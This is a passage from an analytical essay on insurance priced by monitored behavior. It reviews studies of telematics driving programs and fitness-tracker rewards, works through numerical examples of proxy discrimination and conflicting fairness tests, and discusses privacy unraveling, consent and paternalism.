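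Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2019), in *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking*, followed customers of a usage-based insurance program for up to 26 weeks and found that they drove more safely after joining. Hard braking fell by about 21%, but mileage did not. The insurer had sensor data only on people who joined, and only from the day they joined, so some of the change could have come from the season or from growing experience, especially among new drivers.

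Ebert, McDonald and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by assigning drivers at random in *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving*. Their results also appeared in the journal *Accident Analysis & Prevention*, as *A national randomized field experiment testing the impact of simulated usage-based insurance*. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which insurers partly fund, paid for the work.

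The researchers recruited drivers through social media and monitored them with a phone app for six weeks. They then divided 1,449 of them into four groups for 12 weeks. The control group was monitored but got no feedback or money. A "standard feedback" group received weekly texts with scores for four behaviors and could earn up to $100 at the end, much as in an insurer's program. The last two groups could earn the same money but concentrated on one behavior at a time. The program chose the behavior for one group, and drivers in the other chose their own.

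All three groups with feedback improved by similar amounts. Compared with the control group, they cut speeding by 11% to 13%, hard braking by 16% to 21% and rapid acceleration by 16% to 25%. The table compares the control group with the standard feedback group during the 12 weeks and in the six weeks after the feedback and rewards ended.

| | Control, 12 weeks | Feedback, 12 weeks | Control, next 6 weeks | Feedback, next 6 weeks |
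|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding (minutes per hour) | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Hard brakes per 100 miles | 9.7 | 7.8 | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| Rapid accelerations per 100 miles | 11.5 | 9.2 | 11.8 | 9.3 |
| Handheld phone use (minutes per hour) | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

Phone use did not fall, probably because of how the app scored it. At the start, the average driver handled a phone for about 6% of driving time but scored 93 out of 100, so few people tried to improve. Earlier trials that focused on phone use, some with weekly rewards, did reduce it among insurance customers.

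The improvements also earned drivers little. On average, the groups with feedback received $2.67 more than the control group would have received for its driving. The standard group cut hard braking and rapid acceleration by a fifth and also reduced some speeding, but its overall score rose by less than three points out of 100. If an insurer's score works similarly, a customer could make a real effort and barely notice a difference in the premium.

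The control group was monitored too, so the trial measures the effect of feedback and money, but not any effect of knowing about the monitoring. About half of the control drivers who answered the final survey said the program had helped them drive more safely, though they had received no feedback. Knowing about the app may have helped them, but their answers are also a reason to be wary when an insurer cites satisfied customers as evidence of safety.

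### Do the habits last, and do crashes fall?

Six weeks after the rewards stopped, the standard group's overall safety score was still higher than the control group's. The differences in hard braking and rapid acceleration were about as large as before, though no longer statistically significant.

But the app was still recording during those six weeks. In the program that Jin and Vasserman studied, the device came out of the car and claims went up. Drivers may be more likely to keep better habits when rewards end than when monitoring ends, which would reconcile the two results. The studies also differ in other ways, and six weeks is a short time.

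Lee, Li and Liu (2025), in *The Role of Monitoring Effect in Risk Classification*, analyzed a year-long randomized experiment by an insurer and a large Asian car rental company. Drivers braked and accelerated less harshly while a device monitored them. After monitoring ended, most kept part of the improvement, but some drove more riskily than they had before the experiment, perhaps because they had come to see careful driving as something they did for a reward.

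There is less evidence on crashes. In the final survey of the trial by Ebert and colleagues, 5.2% of drivers in the feedback groups reported a crash in the previous 18 weeks, the same share as in the control group. But the trial was far too small to show whether feedback prevents crashes, and a third of those 18 weeks came before the feedback began.

Penn Medicine's *Safe driving habits boosted by insurance plans* (2026) quotes Ebert as saying that US crashes could fall by 300,000 a year, about 5% of the national total, if everyone enrolled in a program like this. A trial would need more than 100,000 drivers in each group to detect a 5% fall over a similar period. Ebert's estimate is extrapolated from driving behavior and includes many people who have so far chosen not to join.

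The fall in liability claims is better evidence that monitoring prevents crashes, because these claims come from collisions in which the customer was at least partly at fault. In *Exploring the Resistance to Data Technology*, the legal scholar Ben-Shahar (2023) goes further and treats tracking by car insurers as a technology that saves lives. It may well save lives, but the studies described here counted claims, reported crashes and hard stops, not deaths.

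### Does an Apple Watch make people exercise?

Discovery, which owns Vitality, commissioned the research institute RAND Europe to evaluate its Apple Watch offer, in which members pay less for the watch in months when they exercise more. *Incentives and physical activity* (Hafner, Pollard and van Stolk, 2018) used records for 422,643 members in the UK, the US and South Africa, about 91,000 of whom took the watch. It compared these members' activity before and after they took the watch, and adjusted for seasons and trends using a comparison group of members who earned only ordinary weekly rewards, such as a free coffee.

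Buyers recorded activity on 34% more days, or about 4.8 extra days a month. The increase lasted throughout the two years of payments.

Recorded activity can rise without any extra exercise, because people keep a watch on when they would have left a phone on a desk. To check for this, the researchers looked separately at members who had already used a heart-rate tracker. Among them, the increase was 11% instead of 28% in the UK, 14% instead of 44% in South Africa, and 26% instead of 31% in the US.

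Hafner and colleagues expected smaller increases in this group because its members were already more active. That explains little of the difference in the UK, where the group had recorded 13.5 active days a month before getting the watch, compared with 13.2 for all buyers. Gym visits are harder to miscount because the gym confirms them, and they rose by 8% to 10.5% among people who already went to a gym. The real increase in exercise may therefore be closer to 10% than 34%, although a first tracker might also motivate people in a way that a second does not.

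Even the smaller figure may not be due to the watch, because someone who has just decided to get fit may order a watch for that reason. The sample also excluded anyone who had quit Vitality, which probably removed some people who had lost interest.

The study's most striking increases were among obese members who had been least active. Their recorded activity roughly doubled in South Africa and tripled in the US. But the researchers had picked this group partly for its low activity, and people picked when their activity is low tend to become more active anyway. These members were also less likely to take the watch.

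A later RAND study, *The Vitality Active Rewards with Apple Watch Benefit* (Romanelli, Parkinson and colleagues, 2023), followed British members until September 2022. It found 40% more active days with a first watch, 13% more with a second and 11% more with a third. The increase with the first watch seemed to continue after the payments ended. Like the first study, this one measured activity, not health or medical costs.

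### Trials that pay people to walk

Randomized trials confirm that money can get people to be more active, but how it is paid makes a large difference. Patel, Asch and colleagues (2016), in *Framing Financial Incentives to Increase Physical Activity Among Overweight and Obese Adults*, gave 281 employees a goal of 7,000 steps a day for 13 weeks. The control group, which got only daily feedback, met the goal on 30% of days. People who earned $1.40 for each successful day met it on 35%, not a statistically significant improvement. Others received the money in advance and lost $1.40 for each day they missed. They met the goal on 45% of days. Vitality's watch offer also relies on the threat of a loss. After the payments stopped, the groups no longer differed significantly.

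Hafner and colleagues' review of earlier research describes another such trial, with 304 employees of one American company. Steps increased significantly only when people were paid for both their own steps and their team's, not for either alone. In a smaller trial of 66 people, regular reminders raised activity about as much as discounts.

The review also covers two surveys of randomized trials, one of 11 studies and one of 12. Both found that payments increased exercise when people had to earn them, while gifts such as free gym membership increased it less or not at all. Exercise usually dropped after the payments ended, and the improvement lasted more than a year in only one of the 11 studies. This is a problem for a life insurer, which needs people to stay active for decades. It could keep paying, as Vitality does, but it would then have to recover the cost of the rewards every year.

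### Workplace wellness and medical costs

More walking would lower an insurer's costs only if it improved people's health. The largest trials to test this sort of claim studied workplace wellness programs, which offer employees screenings, classes and rewards.

For *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (2019), Jones, Molitor and Reif randomly offered a wellness program to about two-thirds of 4,834 employees at the University of Illinois. Employees offered the program were more likely to get health screenings than those who weren't, but after more than two years the researchers found no significant effect on medical spending, productivity or other health behavior.

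The Illinois study also tested the method behind most favorable claims, which is to compare participants with non-participants. Employees who chose to take part already had lower medical spending and healthier habits in the year before the program began. The program appeared to work when the researchers ignored the random assignment and used this comparison, but it appeared to fail when they compared the randomly assigned groups.

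*Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (Song and Baicker, 2019) reports a larger trial at BJ's Wholesale Club, an American retail chain. The researchers introduced a wellness program at 20 randomly chosen worksites out of 160, which together had 32,974 employees. After 18 months, employees at the 20 sites were 8.3 percentage points more likely to say they exercised regularly and 13.6 points more likely to say they were managing their weight. Their blood pressure, cholesterol, body mass index, medical spending and absences did not differ significantly from those of other employees. A follow-up at three years found much the same.

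These trials are a good reason to doubt savings like those UnitedHealthcare claimed for its step program, unless a randomized comparison supports them. The trials don't prove that Vitality fails to improve health, because neither program they tested priced insurance by daily activity, and heart disease can take longer than three years to develop or prevent.

### Preventing losses or sorting customers

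Car insurers have the better case that monitoring prevents losses. Hard braking and speeding are closely linked to the accidents an insurer pays for, and a driver can change both habits right away. But a short, voluntary program has only a modest overall effect. If 10% to 20% of new customers complete one and their claims fall by 30%, total claims from new customers fall by at most 3% to 6% for six months.

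When monitoring improves people's driving, it can also make it harder for insurers to tell careful drivers from risky ones. Lee and colleagues found that riskier drivers improved more while they were monitored. Suppose a careful driver normally brakes hard 4 times per 100 miles and a risky one 12 times, but under monitoring they do so 3 and 5 times. The insurer gives both a discount because they look fairly similar, but the risky driver goes back to 12 once the device is gone. In the rental-car experiment, ignoring this pattern more than doubled the share of drivers the insurer would have misclassified. Monitoring people for as long as they are insured avoids much of the problem, because they then have to keep driving carefully to keep the discount.

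Life and health insurers have much weaker evidence that their programs prevent illness or death. They can still profit from these programs by attracting healthy customers, but that doesn't prevent any deaths, because the people more likely to die early are insured elsewhere or not at all.

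## Whom does pricing by behavior disadvantage?

Insurers that sort customers by behavior also partly sort them by job, neighborhood, health and ethnicity. People who work at night or drive on crowded streets may pay more than others who drive just as carefully, and people who are ill may miss out on rewards for exercise. Researchers have measured price gaps for location, an older rating factor, but the disadvantages from driving scores and fitness trackers are mainly inferred from how the scoring works.

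### Three meanings of discrimination

An insurer discriminates directly when it uses a protected trait, such as ethnicity, to calculate a premium. EU law forbids using sex this way, for example. Proxy discrimination, which is harder to see, occurs when the insurer leaves the trait out but another variable substitutes for it, so the trait still partly affects the price. Average prices are unequal when one group pays more than another on average, for whatever reason.

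*Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) illustrates proxy discrimination with two health insurance factors. In some countries, a customer's native language closely tracks ethnicity but has little effect of its own on claims, so using it mainly brings ethnicity into the price. Diabetes is a harder case because it raises medical costs but is also more common in some ethnic groups, so it can act partly as a proxy. The researchers would let an insurer keep using diabetes but remove the part of its weight that comes from ethnicity.

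### A price free of proxy discrimination

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 drivers, half in group A and half in group B. Half of the drivers mostly drive at night. Group B makes up 80% of the night drivers and 20% of the day drivers. Day drivers each cost the insurer $500 a year in group A and $700 in group B. Night drivers each cost $600 in group A and $800 in group B.

If the insurer ignores group and charges each set of drivers its average cost, night drivers pay $760 and day drivers pay $540. Driving at night adds $220 to the price but only $100 to the expected cost in either group. The other $120 arises because the higher-cost group makes up a larger share of night drivers than of day drivers, which affects the price even if the insurer doesn't know any driver's group.

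Lindholm and colleagues describe the problem with two formulas. Let μ(*x*, *d*) be the expected cost of a driver with conduct *x* in group *d*. The blind price is

Σ μ(*x*, *d*) · P(*d* | *x*),

where the sum runs over the groups and P(*d* | *x*) is group *d*'s share of the drivers with conduct *x*. The discrimination-free price is

Σ μ(*x*, *d*) · P\*(*d*),

where P\*(*d*) is a group mix that stays the same whatever the conduct. The obvious choice is the mix among all customers, which here is half and half. Night drivers then pay the average of $600 and $800, which is $700, and day drivers pay $600. The price of driving at night falls to its true cost of $100.

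| Pricing method | Day price | Night price | Group A's average | Group B's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses group directly | $500 (A), $700 (B) | $600 (A), $800 (B) | $520 | $780 | $260 |
| Blind to group | $540 | $760 | $584 | $716 | $132 |
| Discrimination-free | $600 | $700 | $620 | $680 | $60 |
| One price for all | $650 | $650 | $650 | $650 | $0 |

Group B still pays $60 more on average under the discrimination-free price because more of its members drive at night. The method removes proxy discrimination but does not necessarily make the groups' average prices equal.

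The correction also doesn't help everyone in group B. Compared with the blind price, night drivers pay $60 less and day drivers pay $60 more, whichever group they are in. The fifth of group B who drive by day therefore pay more, even though the correction lowers their group's average price.

The correction can even raise the average price for a whole group. Suppose the costs of groups A and B were swapped, making B the cheaper group. The blind price would then be $640 at night and $660 by day, even though night driving is riskier for everyone. The discrimination-free prices would still be $700 at night and $600 by day, and group B's average would rise from $644 to $680. Lindholm and colleagues warn that their method does not try to correct for historical or current injustice.

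### What the method requires

The insurer has to know, or estimate, how much each group costs to insure. It needs data on ethnicity to work out the formula, though it does not need a new customer's ethnicity to quote a price. An insurer that never collects such data, perhaps to avoid suspicion of discrimination, cannot calculate the correction.

Researchers have tried to reduce this problem. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) addresses insurers that have protected information on only some customers, and *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) addresses those that have it only in a privacy-protected form. The data must still cover each combination of group and conduct. If no one in group A drove at night, the insurer would have no figure for what a night driver from that group costs.

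The corrected prices may also fail to cover all the claims. They do cover them in the driving example, because group B costs $200 more both by day and at night. In an illustrative health portfolio that Lindholm and colleagues use, women's extra cost is larger among smokers, and discrimination-free prices cover only 110.77 of 112 in claims. The insurer could make up the difference by using a slightly different group mix to calculate the prices.

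Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, instead define a price as free of discrimination if small shifts in the protected trait have no effect on it. They look for the smallest adjustment to the insurer's probabilities that achieves this while keeping expected losses the same for each set of permitted characteristics. Such an adjustment may not exist when there are several protected traits, so they propose finding one for each trait separately and combining the results.

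### Why fairness tests conflict

Computer scientists have proposed several tests that compare groups. Three are common:

- **Demographic parity.** Prices have the same distribution in both groups, so neither pays more on average.
- **Equalized odds.** Among people who turn out to have the same claims, prices have the same distribution in both groups.
- **Calibration**, also called predictive parity or sufficiency. Among people who pay the same price, claims have the same distribution in both groups.

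In the driving example, the first two tests require the same price for everyone, unless the insurer uses group directly. Any extra charge for night driving falls mostly on group B, which violates demographic parity. The discrimination-free prices also violate equalized odds. If every crash costs $10,000, a driver with an expected cost of $700 has a 7% chance of crashing. Among drivers who crash, those in group B paid $682 on average and those in group A paid $623. Charging everyone $650 would satisfy both tests, but drivers would save nothing by avoiding night driving.

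That single price fails calibration badly, because group A drivers who pay it cost the insurer $520 on average and group B drivers $780. The discrimination-free price fails too. Among drivers who pay $700, those in group A cost $600 and those in group B $800. If the insurer knows only when people drive, it can pass the calibration test only by using group directly, which is the most obvious form of discrimination. Because the groups have different costs, no price can pass the third test and either of the first two.

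*A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a seemingly fair price that fails all three tests. The expected claim depends on a single permitted factor, and the protected trait adds nothing to the prediction. But the trait is correlated with that factor and with a second one that affects only how widely claims vary. The calibration failure matters less than it may seem, because average claims still match prices whatever a person's trait, and only the spread of claims differs.

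Passing a fairness test does not rule out discrimination either. In *What is fair?* (2024), Lindholm, Richman and colleagues construct a price that satisfies demographic parity but includes a factor that is useful only for inferring the protected trait. They also construct a price that passes all three tests while using the trait directly.

They also object to demographic parity on practical grounds, because whether an insurer passes depends on who its customers are. A rival whose night drivers came equally from groups A and B could charge more for night driving and pass, while the first insurer would fail with the same prices. A regulator would struggle to explain why only one of them could use night driving to set prices.

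### Which test should insurers use?

Baumann and Loi (2023) defend calibration in *Fairness and Risk*. According to *Algorithmic Fairness, Risk, and the Dominant Protective Agency* (2023), a commentary on their paper, they conclude that calibration is the only morally defensible group test for insurers. Calibration fits actuarial fairness because it rules out charging two groups the same price when one costs more to insure.

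The driving example shows why this is attractive. Even under the blind price, every group B driver pays less than their expected cost. The most overcharged driver is in group A, drives at night, and pays $760 against an expected cost of $600. Someone who cares mainly about whether people pay for their own risk would say group A has the stronger complaint.

A supporter of solidarity could answer that calibration takes each group's costs as given. If group B's claims are higher because its members live near dangerous roads, they pay more for that disadvantage under calibrated pricing. Crude pricing can also pass a calibration test. An insurer could charge everyone in a neighborhood the same premium and pass if both groups there had similar claims, even though careful drivers in both were paying for careless ones.

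The choice between these views is partly political, but mathematics can clarify the trade-off between them. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, study how similar an insurer can make the mix of groups across its price classes while still charging everyone a price that matches their risk. They prove that there is a limit beyond which making the classes more alike forces the insurer to charge some people too much or too little for their risk. In the driving example, the insurer could make the mix identical by merging the day and night classes, but its prices would then no longer reflect the $100 difference in risk between them.

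Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, compared a conventional statistical model with XGBoost, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees. XGBoost predicted claims more accurately but widened the disparities between women and men. Of the corrections tested, one did most for equality between groups and another did most for treating similar individuals alike. Boonen and colleagues therefore look for combinations of models that offer a compromise, but someone must still decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

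### A price gap in Illinois

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) tested 34 Illinois car insurers using quotes that ProPublica and Consumer Reports published in 2017. The quotes differed only in the address of the imaginary customer, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drove a 2016 Toyota Camry.

Her average quote was $482 a year in ZIP codes where most residents were not white, and $356 elsewhere. Quotes were about 35% higher in the mostly non-white ZIP codes, but claims costs there were only 11.6% higher, according to the state's figures. After adjusting for those costs and for whether the address was in Chicago, the researchers found that all 34 insurers charged more in the mostly non-white ZIP codes, by $34 to $158 a year.

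Huang and Hooker presumed that each insurer was unfair until the data showed otherwise, the reverse of an ordinary statistical test. An insurer passed only if its quotes showed that the gap was within both $18.51 a year (5% of the average premium) and roughly a 25% difference in price. Huang and Hooker took these limits from existing regulatory guidance and proposals, including a draft Colorado rule on testing life insurers' models. All 34 insurers failed.

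Whether an insurer fails depends on the limits. Garrison, which had the smallest gap, charged about 9% more in the mostly non-white ZIP codes. That was well within the percentage limit, and Garrison failed only because the $34 difference exceeded the dollar limit of $18.51.

The researchers also looked for proxy discrimination. They estimated how strongly each insurer's quotes followed local claims costs, then added an indicator for mostly non-white ZIP codes and checked whether the estimate changed. A large change would mean that claims costs had been a proxy for race. At 16 of the 34 insurers, the estimate changed by more than 10%, the threshold the researchers chose.

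The usual formula would have cleared all 34. It treats the two estimates as independent, but both come from the same quotes, so they tend to move together. As a result, the formula greatly exaggerates the uncertainty about the difference between them. Huang and Hooker's correction reduced the margin of error by an average of 92%. Regulators who use the usual formula could miss real cases of proxy discrimination.

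However, the claims-cost figure came from the state, and the insurers did not necessarily use it, so the result can't show which of an insurer's own rating factors acted as a proxy. The figure also covered 2012 to 2014, while the quotes were from 2017. The insurance industry objected to the original analysis, arguing that the state's average is a poor measure of each company's risk. Some of the gap may also reflect legitimate factors that the researchers could not see.

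Still, the teacher's credit, car and driving record were the same everywhere, so her quote changed because of her location. A study of ethnicity and car insurance in Bayes Business School's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* also found signs of proxy discrimination. In one insurer's data, standard pricing models gave higher prices for young members of one minority ethnic group than if ethnicity had no influence on the price. The study used modeled prices rather than the premiums customers paid.

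### Night shifts, crowded streets and old phones

These findings are about conventional pricing, but driving scores could have similar effects. People who work at night are most obviously at risk. Progressive's Snapshot counts minutes driven between midnight and 4 a.m. on weekends, so a nurse who drives home from a Saturday shift at 2 a.m. each week builds up a worse record than one who works the same hours only from Monday to Thursday. Snapshot also tracks how regular a person's trips are, which could count against someone whose shifts rotate.

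Driving late at night may well be riskier, so a higher price could be accurate. But a score that counts only minutes driven late at night rates a sober nurse on a familiar route the same as someone driving home from a bar. If night workers come disproportionately from one ethnic group, the insurer could also unintentionally reproduce the proxy discrimination in the driving example.

Crowded streets can have a similar effect on hard braking. Suppose a city driver and a rural driver are equally careful, and each brakes hard once in every 200 times that someone gets in their way. If someone gets in the city driver's way 1,000 times a year and the rural driver's way 200 times, the city driver brakes hard five times and the rural driver once. The city driver may be more likely to crash, since there are more people to collide with, but the score measures that exposure as well as the driver's care.

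An insurer that prices by both ZIP code and braking could charge city drivers twice for the same traffic. Suppose city traffic raises claims by 20%, and the insurer multiplies city premiums by 1.2. If it also applies a braking factor of 1.1 that reflects the same traffic, the city driver pays 32% more than the base rate instead of 20%. Insurers can avoid this by estimating the two factors together instead of adding a driving score to existing rates.

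A driver with an old phone might have trouble joining an app-based program, or might get a less accurate record because the phone's GPS receiver is weak. Some insurers offer a plug-in device or use the car's own connection, but an older car may lack that connection. Insurers in the Maryland survey listed the type of phone among the data they collect, so a model could also link cheap phones to higher risk. The survey doesn't show that any insurer's model has done this.

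All of these effects are plausible, and some follow directly from published scoring rules. Showing that they change what people pay would require data linking premiums and driving scores to drivers' working hours, addresses and phones. The data on participants' incomes and ZIP codes that the Consumer Federation of America has requested would be a start.

### Who can earn a fitness reward?

Rewards for using a tracker favor people who have one. Rock Health's survey found that owners tend to be healthier and wealthier, and older people are generally less likely to wear one. Suppose a life insurer needs an average of $1,000 from each customer, and the 40% who own trackers get 15% off. The standard premium then has to be about $1,064, while tracker owners pay $904. If the owners are healthier, some of that difference reflects lower costs, but an equally healthy person who can't afford a tracker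 still pays $1,064.

Insurers can reduce this problem by subsidizing trackers, as John Hancock does, but the devices may not work equally well for everyone. GAO's *Wearable Technologies* (2026), a report by the US Congress's research and audit agency, found that wearables vary in accuracy and reliability. The Food and Drug Administration does not review wearables sold only for general wellness, which include some fitness trackers and smart rings.

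Skin tone could cause errors in some fitness tracker data. Many trackers measure heart rate by shining light into the skin, and darker skin absorbs more of it. Hospital devices that use light to measure blood oxygen overestimate it more often in Black patients. Results for heart rate on wrist trackers are mixed, so the same error may not occur there. Skin tone should not affect step counts, which come from a motion sensor. Any effect on insurance would depend on which measurement the insurer rewards.

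Fitness targets can disadvantage people with disabilities or chronic illnesses more directly. A step target doesn't work for someone who uses a wheelchair. Vitality also accepts workouts measured by heart rate or calories, but drugs such as propranolol slow the heart and limit how much it speeds up during exercise. A heart patient who takes them could work hard and still miss a heart-rate target.

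People with a serious illness may already pay more for life insurance because of their medical records. If the illness then stops them from earning activity points, they miss the discount as well. An insurer could avoid charging for the illness twice by basing targets on what each person can do, but it would then be rewarding effort, which may predict survival less well than fitness does.

### Could driving data replace credit scores?

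Supporters of telematics reply that driving scores should be compared with the factors insurers already use. Credit scores depend on how people borrow and repay, and tend to be lower among Black and Hispanic Americans. Insurers that price by ZIP code charge people partly for what their neighbors do. A driving score at least records something about the driver, who can often improve it. For the teacher in Illinois, a good driving record could reduce what she pays for her address, but only if her insurer gave the address less weight.

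In *What is fair?*, Lindholm and colleagues describe an ideal case in which driving data captures every relevant difference between how men and women drive. Sex would then add nothing to the prediction, so a price that left it out would involve no proxy discrimination.

This may not hold in real data. When the researchers added 13 driving features to the claims model, the weight on being male grew.

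Better measurement can also widen the price gap between groups. Suppose group B's extra $200 in the driving example comes entirely from time spent on dangerous roads, and a device can now measure that time. The insurer could then charge everyone their expected cost without knowing anyone's group, which would end the proxy discrimination. But group B would pay $260 more than group A on average, up from $132 under the blind price. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether one objects to proxies or to unequal prices.

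So far, insurers seem to have mostly added driving data to the older factors rather than replaced them. DeLong writes that insurers with telematics programs still use characteristics unrelated to driving. His article is advocacy and does not compare companies' formulas before and after they adopted telematics. Some insurers may have dropped credit scores or given them less weight, and their rate filings with state regulators could show this.

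Most insurers will probably keep using credit scores for practical reasons. Only about one in eight policies in Maryland was enrolled in telematics in 2023, so insurers there had no driving score from these programs for the great majority of customers. An insurer could fill the gap by requiring everyone to accept monitoring or by buying driving records from carmakers and data brokers. Both would make it less dependent on credit scores but would considerably reduce customers' privacy.

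Competition also discourages insurers from dropping credit scores. If the scores still improve predictions after an insurer has added driving data, a company that drops them on its own risks losing low-risk customers to its rivals. Regulators could ask insurers to show how much accuracy they would lose by removing credit scores from a model that already includes driving data. Insurers have little reason to keep the scores if the loss is small, but if it is large, they probably won't give them up unless a law makes all of them do so at once.

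## Is consent to monitoring free, and may an insurer steer how people live?

Most people who share driving or fitness data through an insurer's program have agreed to do so, unlike the many GM drivers whose records reached insurers through data brokers without their knowledge. But their choice is less free if the price of refusing rises as more customers agree. Many also know little about what happens to their data. Even free and informed consent would not settle whether an insurer should reward one way of living over another, or how far people should pay for their own risks.

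### How disclosure spreads

Lawmakers often try to protect privacy by giving people control over their data. Peppet (2011) argues in *Unraveling Privacy* that this control can defeat its purpose. Once people can easily prove good things about themselves, those with the best records will do so for a discount, and those who stay silent will look as if they have something to hide. Economists call this unraveling. They first used the idea to explain why honest sellers reveal the quality of their goods, and Judge Richard Posner later applied it to personal information.

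Suppose five drivers cost an insurer $400, $600, $800, $1,000 and $1,200 a year, and each pays the average of $800. The insurer then offers a device that measures each driver's cost exactly. Drivers who use it pay their own cost, and the others pay the average cost of everyone who declines it.

| Drivers still silent | Price of silence | What the cheapest of them would save by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
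| $400, $600, $800, $1,000, $1,200 | $800 | $400 |
| $600, $800, $1,000, $1,200 | $900 | $300 |
| $800, $1,000, $1,200 | $1,000 | $200 |
| $1,000, $1,200 | $1,100 | $100 |
| $1,200 | $1,200 | $0 |

The $400 driver discloses first. This raises the price for the other four to $900, although none of them drives any differently, and gives the $600 driver more reason to disclose. The process continues until only the $1,200 driver has not disclosed, and the insurer can then infer that driver's cost as exactly as the device would have measured it.

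Everyone who disclosed did so voluntarily, but not all of them gained. The $800 driver pays the same as before the program but now has a device in the car. That driver joined only because refusing would have cost $1,000.

This happens as long as the insurer charges unmonitored drivers enough to cover their claims, even if it doesn't suspect any of them of hiding bad driving.

### Why low enrollment does not refute the argument

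Now suppose each driver values their privacy at $300. The $400 driver still joins, because saving $400 leaves them $100 better off. The $600 driver would save $300, which only makes up for the lost privacy, so they have no reason to join and the process stops.

The four drivers who refused monitoring each pay $100 more than before. All five together still pay $4,000, but one has given up privacy worth $300, so the group is $300 worse off.

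Although only about one in eight policies in Maryland was enrolled in telematics in 2023, refusing may still have cost drivers money. Low enrollment doesn't prove that unraveling has begun, though. Some drivers may not have heard of the programs, and some insurers may fund the discounts out of profits. A better test is whether people who stay out pay more as others join, after allowing for market-wide changes in claims.

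Enrollment could also rise if sharing became easier. If a car's built-in connection cut the burden of monitoring from $300 to $150, the $600 and $800 drivers would join as well, and the premium for drivers who don't share their data would reach $1,100. Peppet put enrollment in Progressive's program at roughly 10,000 customers at the time he wrote. By 2023, insurers in Maryland alone had enrolled more than 300,000 policies.

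Peppet describes other things that can stop unraveling. People may not have the information and be unable to prove that they don't. Buyers may also fail to draw conclusions from silence. Before a 1990 US law required nutrition labels, makers of low-fat salad dressing used them and makers of fattier ones did not, so buyers could mistake very fatty dressings for moderately fatty ones. Social norms can also stop unraveling. When colleges made submitting scores from the SAT admissions test optional, Black and female applicants were more likely than others to withhold respectable scores, perhaps because many thought the test was biased.

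Peppet doubts that these limits will protect insurance customers much, because insurers are experts who know what a refusal to share data can mean. He may overestimate how much drivers know about their own risk. They know roughly how fast they drive, but not what score an insurer's formula would give them. A careful driver who fears a bad score might decline monitoring, which keeps the average cost of the unmonitored group lower and slows the process.

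### What people know when they agree

People have many reasons to decline monitoring besides bad driving. Some value their privacy or don't want the effort of driving more carefully, and others dislike an insurer taking an interest in their daily lives. For *Trouble with autonomy in behavioral insurance* (2022), Tanninen, Lehtonen and Ruckenstein held focus groups with 46 people in Finland, where two life insurers had introduced policies that came with activity tracking. One customer was happy with traditional insurance, which pays when something goes wrong, and did not want "the insurance company's helping hand".

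Most participants did not find the tracking too invasive, mainly because it was voluntary. One said she liked the policies because "there is the opportunity to say no". The insurers recruited the participants, so the groups may have included too few people who strongly disliked the idea. Still, their answers suggest that many people would object to the same tracking if it were mandatory.

Fitness tracker makers also ask for consent, usually through a privacy policy. In *Privacy in consumer wearable technologies*, Doherty, Baldwin and colleagues (2025) rated the policies of 17 makers on 24 criteria. The average policy was 6,113 words long and would take about 26 minutes to read. Thirteen makers received the worst rating for reporting how often governments and others request users' data, and seven received it for default settings that did not protect privacy. Twelve received the best rating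 for letting users see their own data.

None of the 24 criteria deals specifically with insurers, so we cannot tell from the ratings how many makers could pass data to an insurer. A good written policy may also be a poor guide to what a company does. Fitbit was among the makers with the fewest bad ratings, but in 2023 a privacy group complained to European regulators that Fitbit made users accept international transfers of their data or delete their accounts. People who have already paid for a tracker have a strong reason to accept such terms.

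Many users do not know what they have accepted. *What Clinicians Should Tell Patients About Wearable Devices and Data Privacy* cites a survey of 106 people with health or fitness apps and devices, in which 53% did not know how their device handled their personal information. The sample was small and not representative, but the result is unsurprising because the policies are so long. In *The uncertain element*, Tanninen, Lehtonen and Ruckenstein found similar confusion and doubt about how insurers use data. They conclude that notifying people and asking for their consent is not enough to make data practices trustworthy.

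### When a discount is a penalty

Insurers usually describe monitoring as a way to earn a discount. Whether missing out on the discount is a penalty depends on who pays for it, so Cevolini and Esposito oversimplify when they write in *From pool to profile* that denying someone a reward is "already in itself a kind of penalty".

Suppose an insurer has 100 customers who each cost it $800, and 40 of them accept monitoring for $80 off. If those 40 then drive more carefully and their claims fall by $80 each, the savings cover the discount, and the other 60 still pay $800. If nobody drives differently, the insurer has to raise the standard price to $832 to break even. Monitored customers then pay $752, and everyone else pays an extra $32 for refusing. The advertised discount is $80 in both cases, so customers cannot tell from it whether the money comes from safer driving or from higher prices for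 people who refuse.

Claims evidence suggests that some of the discount on car insurance is a genuine reward. But fitness discounts are more likely to be funded by other customers, or by the profit the insurer makes from attracting healthy people.

Even a genuine reward puts more pressure on people with lower incomes to accept monitoring. An extra $300 a year is 0.3% of a $100,000 income but 1.5% of a $20,000 income. Cevolini and Esposito warn that privacy could become a luxury for the wealthy. The pressure is greater in car insurance, which most places legally require drivers to buy, than in life insurance, which people can more easily do without.

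### Who decides what counts as careful?

Behavioral programs also raise an objection about paternalism, or interfering with people's choices for their own good. An insurer decides which habits are healthy or careful, monitors whether customers adopt them, and rewards those who do. *Vital signs*, a study of what companies publish about self-tracking insurance, describes schemes that reward good behavior and give people with poor results a lower "health status". *Tracking lives forging markets* (2020) found that the designers of the Finnish policies wanted the policies to take an active part in customers' lives.

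An insurer's idea of careful behavior can be too narrow. Cevolini and Esposito give the example of a mother who drives to a nightclub at night to bring her son home safely. She is being careful, but a driving score could count the trip against her. A baker who drives to work before dawn may lose either way, since monitoring would record the night driving and refusing to be monitored would mean giving up the reward.

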